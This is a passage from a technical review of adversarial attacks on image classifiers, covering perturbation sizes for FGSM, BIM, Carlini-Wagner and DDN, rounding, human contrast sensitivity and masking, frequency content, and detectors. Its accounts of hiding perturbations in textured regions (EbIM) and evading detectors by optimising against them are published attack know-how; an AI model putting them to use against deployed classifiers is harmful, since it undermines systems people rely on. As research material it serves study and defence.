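| Carlini-Wagner L2, random target | 0.33 | 1.5 | 44.5 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, hardest target | 0.51 | 2.3 | 40.7 dB |
| DeepFool | 0.85 | 3.9 | 36.3 dB |
| FGSM or BIM at 8/255 | at most 1.74 | at most 8 | at least 30.1 dB |
| FGSM or BIM at 0.1 | at most 5.54 | at most 25.5 | at least 20 dB |

FGSM comes close to these limits, while BIM usually stays further inside them. A very small attack has an L2 norm of about 0.2, which corresponds to an average change of 0.9 of one level and a PSNR of about 49 dB.

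A budget of 8/255, which Mądry and colleagues used in 2017, is common on CIFAR-10. An FGSM perturbation at that budget has about five times the L2 norm of the average Carlini-Wagner perturbation for a random target. Much of this gap comes from the fixed budget, which lets an attacker change each value by more than twice the 0.014 (3.6/255) that BIM needed to reach a random label on the undefended 2016 network.

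The best-known early FGSM result on CIFAR-10 does not fit on this scale because the images were preprocessed first. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that FGSM with *ε* = 0.1 gave a convolutional maxout network an error rate of 87.15%, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. (A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums of its inputs.) The preprocessing gave the image values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 was a fifth of a standard deviation, not 25.5 levels. If the preprocessing only stretched the values from a standard deviation of about 0.25, the change would be about 13 levels. With more complicated preprocessing, the change would have no single equivalent in levels.

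The *ε* of 0.007 in the same paper's famous ImageNet panda example is similarly easy to misread. It corresponds to one level, rather than the 1.8 it appears to, because the network rescales its input.

### Why published sizes disagree

Researchers have chosen *ε* for FGSM in at least three ways. They can fix it in advance or, as Carlini and Wagner did, look for the smallest *ε* that works on each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who compared FGSM with DeepFool on two CIFAR-10 networks, chose the smallest single *ε* that made the network mislabel 90% of the data. Under their rule, an image that the network would have mislabeled after a one-level change still gets the full step that harder images need.

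The size of the perturbation varies widely between attacks. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) attacked a nine-layer convolutional network with 92.7% accuracy and measured the mean L2 size of the successful perturbations. It was 5.65 for FGSM, 3.53 for BIM with 100 steps, 0.56 for Carlini-Wagner with five values of *c* and 20 steps for each, and only 0.21 for decoupling direction and norm (DDN). DDN increases the permitted distance by a few per cent whenever the network still classifies the image correctly and reduces it whenever the network is wrong, so it approaches the decision boundary from both sides.

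An FGSM perturbation with an L2 norm of 5.65 must have an *ε* of at least 0.10, whereas Carlini and Wagner's search gave an average of 0.015. The networks differ, but that seems unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold gap. Zhang and colleagues also kept the smallest successful change for each image, but they chose from a limited set of budgets. None of their successful FGSM or BIM images had an L2 norm of 0.7 or less, which suggests that the set contained no budget near 0.015. Their FGSM and BIM figures probably reflect the budgets they tried more than the smallest change the attacks need.

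The Carlini-Wagner figure depends heavily on computing time. With a single value of *c* and 100 steps, the mean fell from 0.56 to 0.38, but the success rate also fell, from 99% to 87%, so the mean may be lower partly because difficult images dropped out. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), which introduced DDN, found that the two attacks performed similarly on CIFAR-10 when Carlini-Wagner ran nine rounds of 10,000 steps, but that DDN always did better when Carlini-Wagner was limited to 100 steps.

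The 2018 comparison also found that DeepFool came close to the strongest attacks, though it did not succeed on every image. In Carlini and Wagner's table, DeepFool needed a change five times as large as their own attack did. They wrote their own version of DeepFool, while the 2018 comparison used one from a public library, so the fivefold gap may not hold for DeepFool in general.

Such differences are a good reason to test many implementations. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 of them on five CIFAR-10 models and ranked DDN first for L2. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that any such attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum distance, since it may have missed a smaller perturbation. They run a pool of attacks and keep the smallest result for each image. They also prefer to plot accuracy across all perturbation sizes, because rankings at a single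 *ε* are unstable. When they changed *ε* from its usual CIFAR-10 value, 17 defences moved at least five places in the L2 ranking.

A stated budget may not mean the same thing for every attack in a table. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) sets the budget at 8/255 for four attacks, but BIM and PGD used the L-infinity norm while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner used L2. The attacks were run on two networks, VGG16 and ViT-B/16. Of the images that these networks had labelled correctly, BIM succeeded on 84% and 68% respectively, PGD on 95% and 89%, DeepFool on 82% and 53%, and Carlini-Wagner on 100% for both. An L2 norm of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image would average a seventh of one level, and even less on a larger image, so the Carlini-Wagner attack can hardly have kept to it. It probably succeeded every time because it could change the image as much as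 it needed to.

### What rounding does to a very small change

Rounding removes any change of less than half a level, so it can erase a small perturbation completely. For example, this would happen if all 3,072 values changed by the same amount and the L2 norm was below about 0.109.

Rounding has a less drastic effect at an L2 norm of 0.2. If the changes follow a bell curve, rounding removes about 41% of them, turns another 48% into changes of one full level, and leaves roughly 10% at two levels or more. The L2 norm rises only slightly, to about 0.21, but the pattern gets coarser and may no longer fool the classifier.

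*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that minimum distances for unrounded images are sometimes of little use. The rounding method also matters. *DMS* (2024) lists the usual choices as rounding up, rounding to the nearest whole number and dropping the decimals. If the software drops the decimals, a value that rose from 100 to 100.7 goes back to 100, while one that fell from 100 to 99.7 becomes 99. This removes small increases and enlarges small decreases, so the image gets slightly darker.

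Attack designers have several ways to deal with this. Carlini and Wagner report that their value-by-value repair never failed. *DMS* uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) looks for a good combination of whole-number changes near the original perturbation. Even with only two options per value, a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² combinations, too many to test one by one.

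DDN rounds after every step, so later steps can correct the errors that rounding introduces. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this helps by running their own attack on ImageNet for 100 steps. The mean L2 change was 1.43 when they rounded only at the end and 0.32 when they rounded after each step. It fell to 0.28 when they also adjusted each step's length to account for rounding. The attack succeeded on every image in all three cases, so rounding only at the end made the perturbation about five times as large as it needed to be.

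### The altered images and their difference images

Carlini and Wagner printed a CIFAR-10 example for every pair of original and target classes, and judged all the L2 and L-infinity images visually indistinguishable from the originals. They made no such claim for their L0 images of CIFAR-10, and described the L0 changes to handwritten digits as noticeable. These were their own impressions, which they did not test with other observers.

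Judging roughly from the measured sizes, FGSM should add a faint coloured grain across the whole picture at 8/255, and a strong one at 0.1 of the pixel range. BIM's grain should be less uniform. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack mostly changes pixel values by a level or two. The L0 version may leave a few pixels plainly the wrong colour.

To show a perturbation by itself, researchers subtract the original image from the altered one. Half the differences may be negative, and a screen cannot display negative values, so Borji adds 128 to each difference in a figure comparing FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on an ImageNet panda. Unchanged pixels then appear mid-grey. Without amplification, an FGSM perturbation of 8 levels has values of 120 and 136 after this shift. A Carlini-Wagner perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.2 has values mostly between 127 and 129 and would look like a blank grey square.

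Papers often amplify the difference between the original and perturbed images to make it visible. *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) shows ImageNet perturbations multiplied by ten. The panda figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* amplifies the perturbation even more, showing the signs of the gradient at full contrast although the attack changed the photograph's pixel values by only one level.

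Stretching each difference image to fill the available range hides the strength of the attack. An FGSM perturbation of 8 levels must be multiplied by about 16 and one of a single level by about 127, but if the two have the same signs, they then look identical. The stretched FGSM pattern is a vivid mosaic of eight colours, including black and white. BIM adds many intermediate colours. A Carlini-Wagner L2 pattern is greyer, with coloured patches where the changes are largest, and an L0 pattern is plain grey with scattered dots. These images show only where the changes lie, but a reader who sees them side by side may think the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack is the mildest and FGSM the harshest. Difference images are much easier to compare if authors state the factor and use the same one for every attack.

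In Luo and colleagues' figures, FGSM perturbations covered the whole photograph, while those from L-BFGS, the optimisation method Szegedy and colleagues had used, were concentrated on the object. In a separate test on AlexNet, an early image classifier, the part of the L-BFGS perturbation inside a box around the object lowered accuracy nearly as much as the whole perturbation. The part outside the box left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher. Objects in CIFAR-10 images usually fill much more of the frame, so the difference in effect between perturbing the object and perturbing the background may be smaller there.

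The choice of example can mislead as much as the amplification. An author who shows only one successful image can easily pick one with an unusually small change. Carlini and Wagner avoided this by always taking the first test image of each class. Luo and colleagues inspected a few hundred ImageNet examples and estimated that FGSM perturbations became slightly visible at about 15 levels. When they allowed perturbations up to roughly the point of visibility, the networks still labelled 10% to 20% of images correctly, and a figure that shows only successful attacks omits those images.

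Papers can also describe perturbations as less visible than the numbers support. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) shows CIFAR-10 images altered by seven-step PGD with *ε* from 0.001 to 0.05, and calls the result at 0.05 visually indistinguishable from the original. That budget allows changes of almost 13 levels. The PSNR would be about 31 dB if the changes were spread evenly between the limits, and 26 dB if they were all at the limits, the same as for the plainly visible Gaussian noise in the earlier frog example. An *ε* of 0.001 is only a quarter of one level, so rounding would restore the original image. The description of the image at 0.05 may be right, but it doesn't replace a test with observers.

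### How the model changes the perturbation

The same photograph can need a much larger change when the attacker faces a different network. Carlini and Wagner repeated their tests on a network trained with defensive distillation, a defence in which one network learns from the probabilities that another assigns. The mean L2 change for a random target rose from 0.33 to 0.60, or from 1.5 to 2.8 levels. (Their table also has a mean L-infinity change of 0.002 for the easiest target, which is probably a misprint. Any change that survives rounding is at least 0.0039, so the mean could only be that low if about half the images needed no change.)

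Adversarial training had a larger effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Training the CIFAR-10 network on DDN examples raised the mean L2 change that DDN needed from 0.21 to 0.71, or from 1.0 to 3.3 levels, and lowered PSNR from 48 to 38 dB. Training on FGSM examples raised the mean only to 0.24. A picture of an attack on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to how an attack on a robust one looks.

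For ordinary networks, an amplified perturbation usually looks like noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, cite earlier work which found that adversarial training makes gradients easier for people to interpret. They extend this to perturbations, which should show recognisable parts of objects for these networks.

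Menn and colleagues suggest this happens because adversarial training favours small gradients. Suppose two neighbouring pixels nearly always have the same value, and a linear classifier needs their weights to add up to 2. Weights of 5 and −3 work as well as 1 and 1, but FGSM would move the pixels in opposite directions with the first pair and in the same direction with the second. The equal weights have a much smaller L2 norm (1.4 instead of 5.8), so training that keeps the norm small would replace some of the speckle with smoother areas that follow the object. This is plausible, but they offer it as an interpretation and did not test it on adversarially trained networks.

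### Recognisable shapes in averaged perturbations

Menn and colleagues tested whether the noise from ordinary networks hides something recognisable. If each network's perturbation contains part of the object plus its own noise, averaging over many networks should cancel the noise and fill in the object. They took 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes, and attacked them on 270 networks. For each network, they made ten copies of each photograph with slightly different random noise, so each final pattern was an average of 2,700 perturbations.

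They then inverted the pattern, because an untargeted attack tends to subtract the features that identify the object. They also rescaled it to the brightness and contrast of a normal photograph. They did not clip the altered images to the valid pixel range. Because a white pixel can only get darker, clipping would have left a faint negative of the photograph in the perturbation, and viewers could have recognised the object from that negative instead of from the attack's own changes.

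For BIM, people who saw only the averaged pattern chose the original class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Twelve people judged each group of 50 patterns, and the 80.7% figure leaves out the best and worst scores in each group. Menn and colleagues did not have the resources to test people on the other attacks or on perturbations from a single network, so they used classifiers for those comparisons. On ImageNet, the classifier was VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks.

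| Who or what named the class | Perturbation | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, ImageNet | averaged | 80.7% | – | – | 5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | averaged | 56.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | single network | 5.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5% |
| Four networks, CIFAR-10 | averaged | 63% | 46% | 21% | 10% |
| Four networks, CIFAR-10 | single network | 9% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

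The CIFAR-10 patterns came from 66 networks, with a BIM budget of 0.03, or just under 8 levels. In the published examples, the averaged patterns for a car and a bird resemble the objects' outlines, and the one for a dog mainly shows its face. A perturbation from one network, which is what an ordinary attack produces, gave the classifiers no usable information about the class.

The shape of a perturbation also seems to affect how well the attack works. On ImageNet, Menn and colleagues gave every perturbation the same strength by moving each value up or down by 0.02, about 5 levels. Random signs left the average accuracy of four test networks at 82.0%. The averaged BIM pattern lowered it to 13.2%, and the pattern from a single network lowered it to 63.3%. When they kept only the part of the averaged pattern on the object, accuracy was between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. With only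 the background part, it was between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though the background covered more of the picture.

So adversarial perturbations can sometimes be meaningful to people, but the 80.7% does not measure how visible an attack is. The participants saw a pattern that had been cleaned up through thousands of computations, with its signs reversed and its contrast greatly increased. They did not have to find it at its real strength in a photograph, and they saw no perturbations of CIFAR-10 images.

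## How image statistics and human vision hide a change

The same change in pixel values can be obvious in one part of a photograph and impossible to find in another. Norms and PSNR don't measure this difference. Vision scientists have measured the main effects, mostly with striped patterns on a plain screen. Their results help predict when people will miss an attack's noise, although photographs are much more complex than stripes.

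### Contrast and fineness

In a typical experiment, an observer looks at light and dark stripes while the researcher lowers their contrast until they fade into plain grey. Contrast here means the difference between the brightest and darkest light divided by their sum. At 1% contrast, the light varies by 1% either side of its average. The threshold is the lowest contrast at which the observer still sees the stripes, and contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. Researchers measure how fine the stripes are in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of the observer's view. A little fingernail at arm's length covers about one degree.

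Fergus Campbell and John Robson published some of the classic measurements of contrast sensitivity in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings* (1968). In good light, people are most sensitive at roughly 2 to 5 cycles per degree, where they can see stripes of well under 1% contrast. Sensitivity falls gently for wider stripes and steeply for narrower ones. At 20 cycles per degree it is typically about a tenth of its peak, and at around 50 or 60 even black and white stripes merge into grey.

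Pixel changes can also be expressed as contrast. The light from a typical screen rises roughly as the 2.2 power of the pixel value, so if neighbouring columns of a mid-grey patch (value 128) alternate between one level up and one level down, the contrast is about 2.2 × 1/128, or 1.7%. Eight levels give about 14%, or 8% on a bright patch (value 220). In dark areas the formula gives higher contrasts, but reflections on the screen and the eye's adaptation to brighter surroundings reduce what people see.

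One-level stripes on mid-grey should therefore be visible near the frequency where the eye is most sensitive and invisible at 20 cycles per degree. An attack's noise is harder to see than regular stripes of the same size, because it spreads its contrast over many frequencies and directions.

### The effect of viewing size

CIFAR-10 images are so small that display size strongly affects how visible a change is. On a 96 dpi screen, where a pixel is 0.26 mm wide, an image at its native size is about 8.5 mm wide and spans 0.8 degrees for a viewer 60 cm away. The finest stripes it can hold are one pixel wide, which makes 16 light-dark pairs across the image, or about 20 cycles per degree. When the image is enlarged eight times, it spans 6.5 degrees and the same stripes have about 2.5 cycles per degree, close to the frequency at which human vision is most sensitive to contrast.

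| Cycles across the image | Native size | Enlarged 5 times | Enlarged 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (broad bands) | 2.5 per degree | 0.5 per degree | 0.3 per degree |
| 8 | 9.9 per degree | 2.0 per degree | 1.2 per degree |
| 16 (one-pixel stripes) | 19.8 per degree | 4.0 per degree | 2.5 per degree |

The middle column corresponds to 160 by 160 pixels, the size at which the CIFAR-10H workers saw the images, although their screens and viewing distances will have varied.

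Enlarging an image helps people see fine grain much more than coarse patterns. At native size, a pattern of two broad bands across the image is already near the spatial frequency to which people are most sensitive. Enlarging it eight times moves it to 0.3 cycles per degree, where people are less sensitive to brightness differences. Fine speckle from an attack may therefore be invisible in a thumbnail and obvious when the reader zooms in, while a soft blotch may be about as easy to see at either size.

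Borji reproduces a well-known blend of Albert Einstein's and Marilyn Monroe's faces that shows how much viewing size can matter. Einstein's face is in the fine detail and Monroe's is in the coarse shading, so a viewer who steps back or squints sees Einstein's face give way to Monroe's.

The visibility of a change also depends on how the image is enlarged. Blocky enlargement repeats each pixel as a square of 8 by 8 screen pixels, while smooth enlargement blends neighbouring values. One-pixel stripes keep their full contrast in a blocky enlargement and gain sharp edges. A sharp-edged stripe pattern is a sum of smooth waves at odd multiples of the basic frequency (one, three, five and so on). Campbell and Robson found that people could tell sharp-edged stripes from smooth ones only when the contrast was high enough for the additional waves to be visible by themselves. The wave at three times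 the basic frequency is too fine to see at native size, at about 60 cycles per degree, but can easily be visible at eight times the size, where it is at 7.5 cycles per degree.

Linear interpolation, a common way to enlarge an image smoothly, joins neighbouring pixel values with straight ramps. Compared with blocky enlargement, it weakens the main frequency of one-pixel stripes by about 36% and the next frequency present by about 79%. That should make a fine adversarial perturbation harder to see. But blocky enlargement also adds a visible grid of edges across the photograph, which may hide part of the perturbation. It is hard to predict which effect is larger on a busy picture. On a smooth one, the perturbation is probably easier to see with blocky enlargement.

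A visibility study on CIFAR-10 needs to report the size of the images on the screen, the viewing distance and the method of enlargement, because results are hard to compare across studies without them.

### Brightness and colour

Changing a pixel's green value affects its brightness more than changing its red or blue value by the same amount. On a standard screen, green supplies about 72% of the brightness of a grey patch, red about 21% and blue about 7%. If an FGSM step of 8 levels raises all three values of a mid-grey pixel, the pixel gets 8 levels brighter. If red and blue go up by 8 while green goes down by 8, the pixel turns slightly magenta and gets darker by the equivalent of 3.4 levels. The two changes have the same L2 and L-infinity norms.

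The rest of the magenta change is a difference in colour, and people see fine colour patterns poorly. Kathy Mullen measured this in 1985 with red-green and blue-yellow stripes, adjusted so that people could not detect them by differences in brightness. Above about 0.5 cycles per degree, people were more sensitive to brightness stripes than to colour stripes. The colour stripes disappeared at 11 or 12 cycles per degree.

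At native size, the finest coloured speckle on a CIFAR-10 image is at about 20 cycles per degree, which is beyond the limit of colour vision, so the viewer can see only the differences in brightness that come with it. Enlarging the image eight times makes the colours coarse enough to see as well. Mullen found that colour sensitivity stays high for very coarse patterns, so the eye's poor colour resolution would do little to hide an attack that gives a whole area of sky a slight pink cast.

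### Smooth skies and busy fur

Photographs contain much more coarse variation than fine variation. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to one-pixel stripes, and its spectrum gives the strength of each. In natural photographs, a wave's amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so its power, the square of the amplitude, is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. For this reason, *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) measures an attack's effect on the amplitudes in percentages. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, averaged the spectra of CIFAR-10 images and also found most of the strength at low frequencies. Gaussian noise, by contrast, is equally strong at all frequencies.

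Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture has a standard deviation of 50 levels and follows the inverse rule exactly. Random noise of 8 levels would then have about 2% of the picture's amplitude at one cycle per image and about 36% at 16 cycles. The picture easily hides the coarse part of the noise, but hides the fine part less well because it has much less fine detail.

These figures are averages over the whole picture, but fine detail is very unevenly distributed. In a patch of sky where the pixel values vary by only 2 levels, adding noise of 8 levels raises the variation to 8.2, about four times the original. In a patch of fur that varies by 30 levels, the same noise raises the variation to 31, which hardly anyone would notice. An attack that makes equally large changes everywhere will usually become visible in the sky first.

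This loss of visibility on a busy background is called masking. Gordon Legge and John Foley measured it in *Contrast Masking in Human Vision*, published in 1980, by asking people to detect faint stripes added to background stripes of varying contrast. When the background contrast was high, the contrast needed to detect the added stripes rose roughly as the 0.6 power of the background contrast, so a background with ten times the contrast made this threshold about four times as high. Very faint background stripes made the added stripes easier to detect, so a slight texture may not hide a change.

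Masking works best when the background and the added pattern have similar frequencies and directions. Fur, gravel and leaves hide fine speckle well, while a broad gradient from dark to light hides it poorly, even if the gradient gives the photograph most of its overall contrast. Strong edges can hide changes very close to them. Borji expects small perturbations to be easier to notice in sketches because they have no background texture, though he did not measure this. People may also notice quite small changes in places they look at closely, such as an animal's eyes.

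### A test of masking with BIM

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, used masking to hide an attack. They had noticed that BIM left visible patterns in the smooth areas of ImageNet photographs, especially when they made the network very certain of the wrong label. Their alternative, the entropy-based iterative method (EbIM), multiplies each step by a strength *E* that can differ from pixel to pixel. For a target label *t*, the update is

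$$x_{ij}\leftarrow x_{ij}-\alpha\,E_{ij}\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,t))_{ij}$$

Ordinary BIM corresponds to *E* = 1 everywhere. EbIM sets *E* from the local entropy of the picture, which measures how varied the grey values around a pixel are. If *p* is the share of neighbouring pixels with a given grey value, the entropy is

$$S_{ij}=-\sum_p p\log p$$

A perfectly flat patch has an entropy of 0. A patch with 16 equally common grey values has an entropy of 4, using logarithms to base 2. In the experiment, Göpfert and colleagues attacked only pixels with an entropy above 4.2.

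The method depends on the network remaining easy to fool when much of the image is off limits. In a demonstration with random strength maps, the attack succeeded in 14 steps when the average strength was 0.43 and in 86 steps when it was 0.04. With fewer pixels available, the attack has to change each of them more, so EbIM's perturbation may have a larger maximum change than BIM's and still be harder to see.

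To test whether observers could see the changes, Göpfert and colleagues took 80 photographs from ImageNet, four from each of 20 classes. They attacked each one with BIM and with EbIM until the image classifier Inception v3 gave a chosen wrong label 99% confidence, which made 240 images including the originals. Each of 35 participants saw every original next to itself, its BIM version and its EbIM version, in random order. They saw each pair for five seconds, then clicked "Identical" or "Different".

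Participants almost always clicked "Identical" when the two images were identical. When one image had been altered, they clicked it less than half the time on average for BIM and more than half the time for EbIM. The difference between the attacks was very large, with an effect size of about 2.29 (0.8 usually counts as large) and a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. This is good evidence that moving the changes into busy regions hides them from people who can compare the image with the original.

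In the paper's own results, participants clicked "Identical" significantly less often for EbIM pairs than for truly identical ones, so they must have noticed some of the changes. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that people did not perceive the EbIM images as different from the originals. The paper treats 50% as the result of random guessing, but a person who cannot see any change should answer as they do for two identical images, which in this task meant clicking "Identical" almost every time.

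The BIM images were also easy to improve on, because the attack had no effective limit on the total change (*ε* was 1.0) and continued past the decision boundary until it reached 99% certainty. EbIM also left some marks, mainly around strong edges, probably because a neighbourhood containing an edge can have high entropy even if part of it is smooth.

None of this directly measures masking on CIFAR-10. A 32×32-pixel photograph of a frog on a leaf has few large areas of texture, and a neighbourhood big enough to give a useful estimate of entropy may include both the frog and the leaf. Masking should still help hide changes, but an attacker has fewer places to put them.

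### Are the perturbations always high-frequency?

Evidence from CIFAR-10 only partly supports the claim, common among researchers, that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. If the claim were always true, people would struggle to see the perturbations at native size, and blurring an image should remove most of them.

Yin and colleagues attacked every CIFAR-10 test image with PGD and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. Against a normally trained network, the perturbations were about equally strong at all frequencies. They were high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, which are strongest at low frequencies. Still, a flat spectrum on a 32 by 32 grid has about 72% of its power in patterns with more than 8 cycles across the width or height, because there are more of these patterns than coarser ones. A perturbation with this spectrum would look like fine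 grain.

The choice of measure can make the same perturbations seem more concentrated at high frequencies. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) attacked 200 CIFAR-10 images with several methods and reports that all of them changed mostly the middle and high frequencies. But it divided each change by the strength of the original image at that frequency. If image strength is inversely proportional to frequency, flat noise would score 16 times higher at 16 cycles than at one. The 2020 result is therefore compatible with the flat spectra that Yin and colleagues found.

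The attack algorithm itself adds some high-frequency content. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues point out in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that the sign function in attacks such as PGD turns some low-frequency information into high-frequency information. If the gradient were a smooth wave across the image, its sign would be a pattern of sharp-edged stripes, with about 19% of its power at higher frequencies than the original wave. An L2 attack avoids this because it doesn't take the sign of the gradient.

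Networks respond to fine patterns that people barely notice. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a coarse part, with up to 12 cycles, and a fine part, with the remaining detail. They show eight photographs that a ResNet-18 labelled correctly from the fine part alone but incorrectly from the coarse part, although the coarse part looked almost the same as the original. They selected these eight to illustrate the effect, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it happens.

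Wang and colleagues also trained networks on one part of each image and tested them on complete, unfiltered images. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Dividing line, in cycles per image | Trained on the coarse part | Trained on the fine part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Networks trained only on coarse structure classified ordinary photographs far more accurately than those trained only on fine detail. The low scores on the right do not mean that fine detail contains no information about the class, because those networks had never seen the coarse structure that dominated the test images. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on the same kind of filtered image, the networks reached over 50% accuracy from fine detail so faint that the researchers had to amplify it to show it in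 print.

Wang and colleagues assume that people can perceive only the coarse part of an image, but they support this with examples and did not test observers. The viewing-size calculation suggests that this assumption is too simple for CIFAR-10. Patterns of 12 to 16 cycles per image are at about 15 to 20 cycles per degree at native size, but at about 1.9 to 2.5 when the image is enlarged eight times, and people see these lower frequencies very well. If people still miss the fine part of an enlarged image, low contrast and masking are better explanations than how fine the detail is.

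Comparing datasets gives the clearest evidence against a general rule. Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected a network's output. For normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, these were towards the high end, but for ImageNet and its smaller version, Tiny ImageNet, they were low to middle. The pattern was similar for another network design. It was also similar when they shrank the ImageNet pictures before training, so image size alone did not seem to explain the difference.

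*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also makes image size an unlikely explanation. On CIFAR-10, both the low- and high-frequency parts of a perturbation fooled normally trained networks, and the high-frequency part did more damage. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes, the low-frequency part did more. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) again found, using 20-step PGD perturbations, that a standard ImageNet model relied less on high frequencies than a standard CIFAR-10 model did.

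A network's design and training also affect which frequencies a perturbation occupies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that the harmful part of an adversarial example lies in the middle and high frequencies for convolutional networks, but in the low and middle frequencies for transformers. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, much like the photographs themselves. Such perturbations should look more like soft blotches than like grain.

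Some attacks are designed to make low-frequency changes. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the internal codes of an image-generating network and has the network draw the altered picture, rather than changing pixels directly. Its perturbations are concentrated at very low frequencies, while those of the pixel-based attacks in the same comparison extend to much higher frequencies.

Two recent studies of models that connect images with language seem to disagree about how well low-frequency attacks work. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) finds that attacks on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, depend on middle and high frequencies, and that attacks restricted to low frequencies are inefficient. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted PGD to one band at a time with a budget of 8/255 and, on 400 samples, found success rates of 79% for low frequencies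 and 82% for high ones. These findings could both be right, because an inefficient attack can still succeed with enough steps and a generous budget. However, it may need a larger change to the image, which matters for visibility.

Making a network respond less to fine, high-frequency patterns is a weak defence. Wang and colleagues did this by smoothing the filters in the first layer of their CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy under PGD with *ε* = 0.03 rose from 0.3% to only 8.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. According to Yin and colleagues, such defences are weak because an attacker who cannot use fine patterns can look for coarser ones. Their normally trained network made many errors when they added a fairly strong wave of almost any frequency. They expect JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, to fail for the same reason.

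Whether people would notice the coarser attacks is less certain. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, cites work that found smaller changes could fool convolutional networks at low frequencies than at high ones, so a low-frequency attack could stay small. Maiya and colleagues disputed an earlier claim that low-frequency changes are visible, judging them imperceptible on the larger datasets. They based this judgement on example pictures, did not test observers, and did not extend it to CIFAR-10.

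### When people miss a change but a computer finds it

An image can look unchanged and still have very unusual statistics. Suppose someone lowers every odd pixel value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by one, so that all 3,072 values are even. Hardly anyone would see a difference, but a computer could detect the change at once because an ordinary photograph has both odd and even values.

Early detectors of adversarial examples used principal component analysis to find subtler traces. This method ranks patterns by how much a set of images varies along them. For photographs, the top patterns are mostly broad areas of light and dark, while the lowest-ranked ones are fine patterns that contribute very little to normal images. A perturbation may therefore be large compared with the normal contribution of the lowest-ranked patterns, even if it is negligible compared with that of the top ones.

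For example, an L2 change of 0.2 spread evenly over all 3,072 patterns changes the strength of each by about 0.0036. If the strength of a top pattern normally varies by 5 from one photograph to another, a change this small is far too little to detect. If a low-ranked pattern normally varies by only 0.002, the same change roughly doubles its typical strength. One such pattern is weak evidence of an attack, but hundreds together could reveal it.

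Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a detector of this kind in 2016, after finding that adversarial images put unusual weight on the low-ranked components. Carlini and Wagner examined it and nine other detectors the following year in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. On MNIST they reproduced the difference, but traced it to the borders of the images. Handwritten digits almost always have black borders, and the attacks had changed some of those pixels. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and clean images.

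A detector that works on current attacks may fail on new ones. An attacker who knows about the detector can add its score to the attack's objective and search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. As Yin and colleagues note, the statistics of a perturbation depend on how the attacker constructs it, and this has led to many false claims about detection. Avoiding the detector may require a larger or differently shaped change, which could make the image look better or worse to a person.

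## Do people still name the same object

The simplest way to test an attack on people is to ask them what the altered picture shows. One group labels the original images and a separate group labels the altered ones, because someone who had just seen a clear photograph of a frog would remember it when the altered version came up. If the second group is less accurate by more than chance would explain, the attack has damaged or replaced something people use to recognise the object.

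People may have seen the change even if the two groups are equally accurate, as Ho-Phuoc's noise test illustrates. They choose from only ten broad classes, so they can name a damaged image of a frog correctly as long as it looks more like a frog than like a ship or a horse. A small study may also miss a small drop in accuracy. Sharif and colleagues used this design on CIFAR-10 and treated disagreement between the groups as proof that two images look different, but agreement only as a sign that they are probably similar.

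### Two large budgets on CIFAR-10

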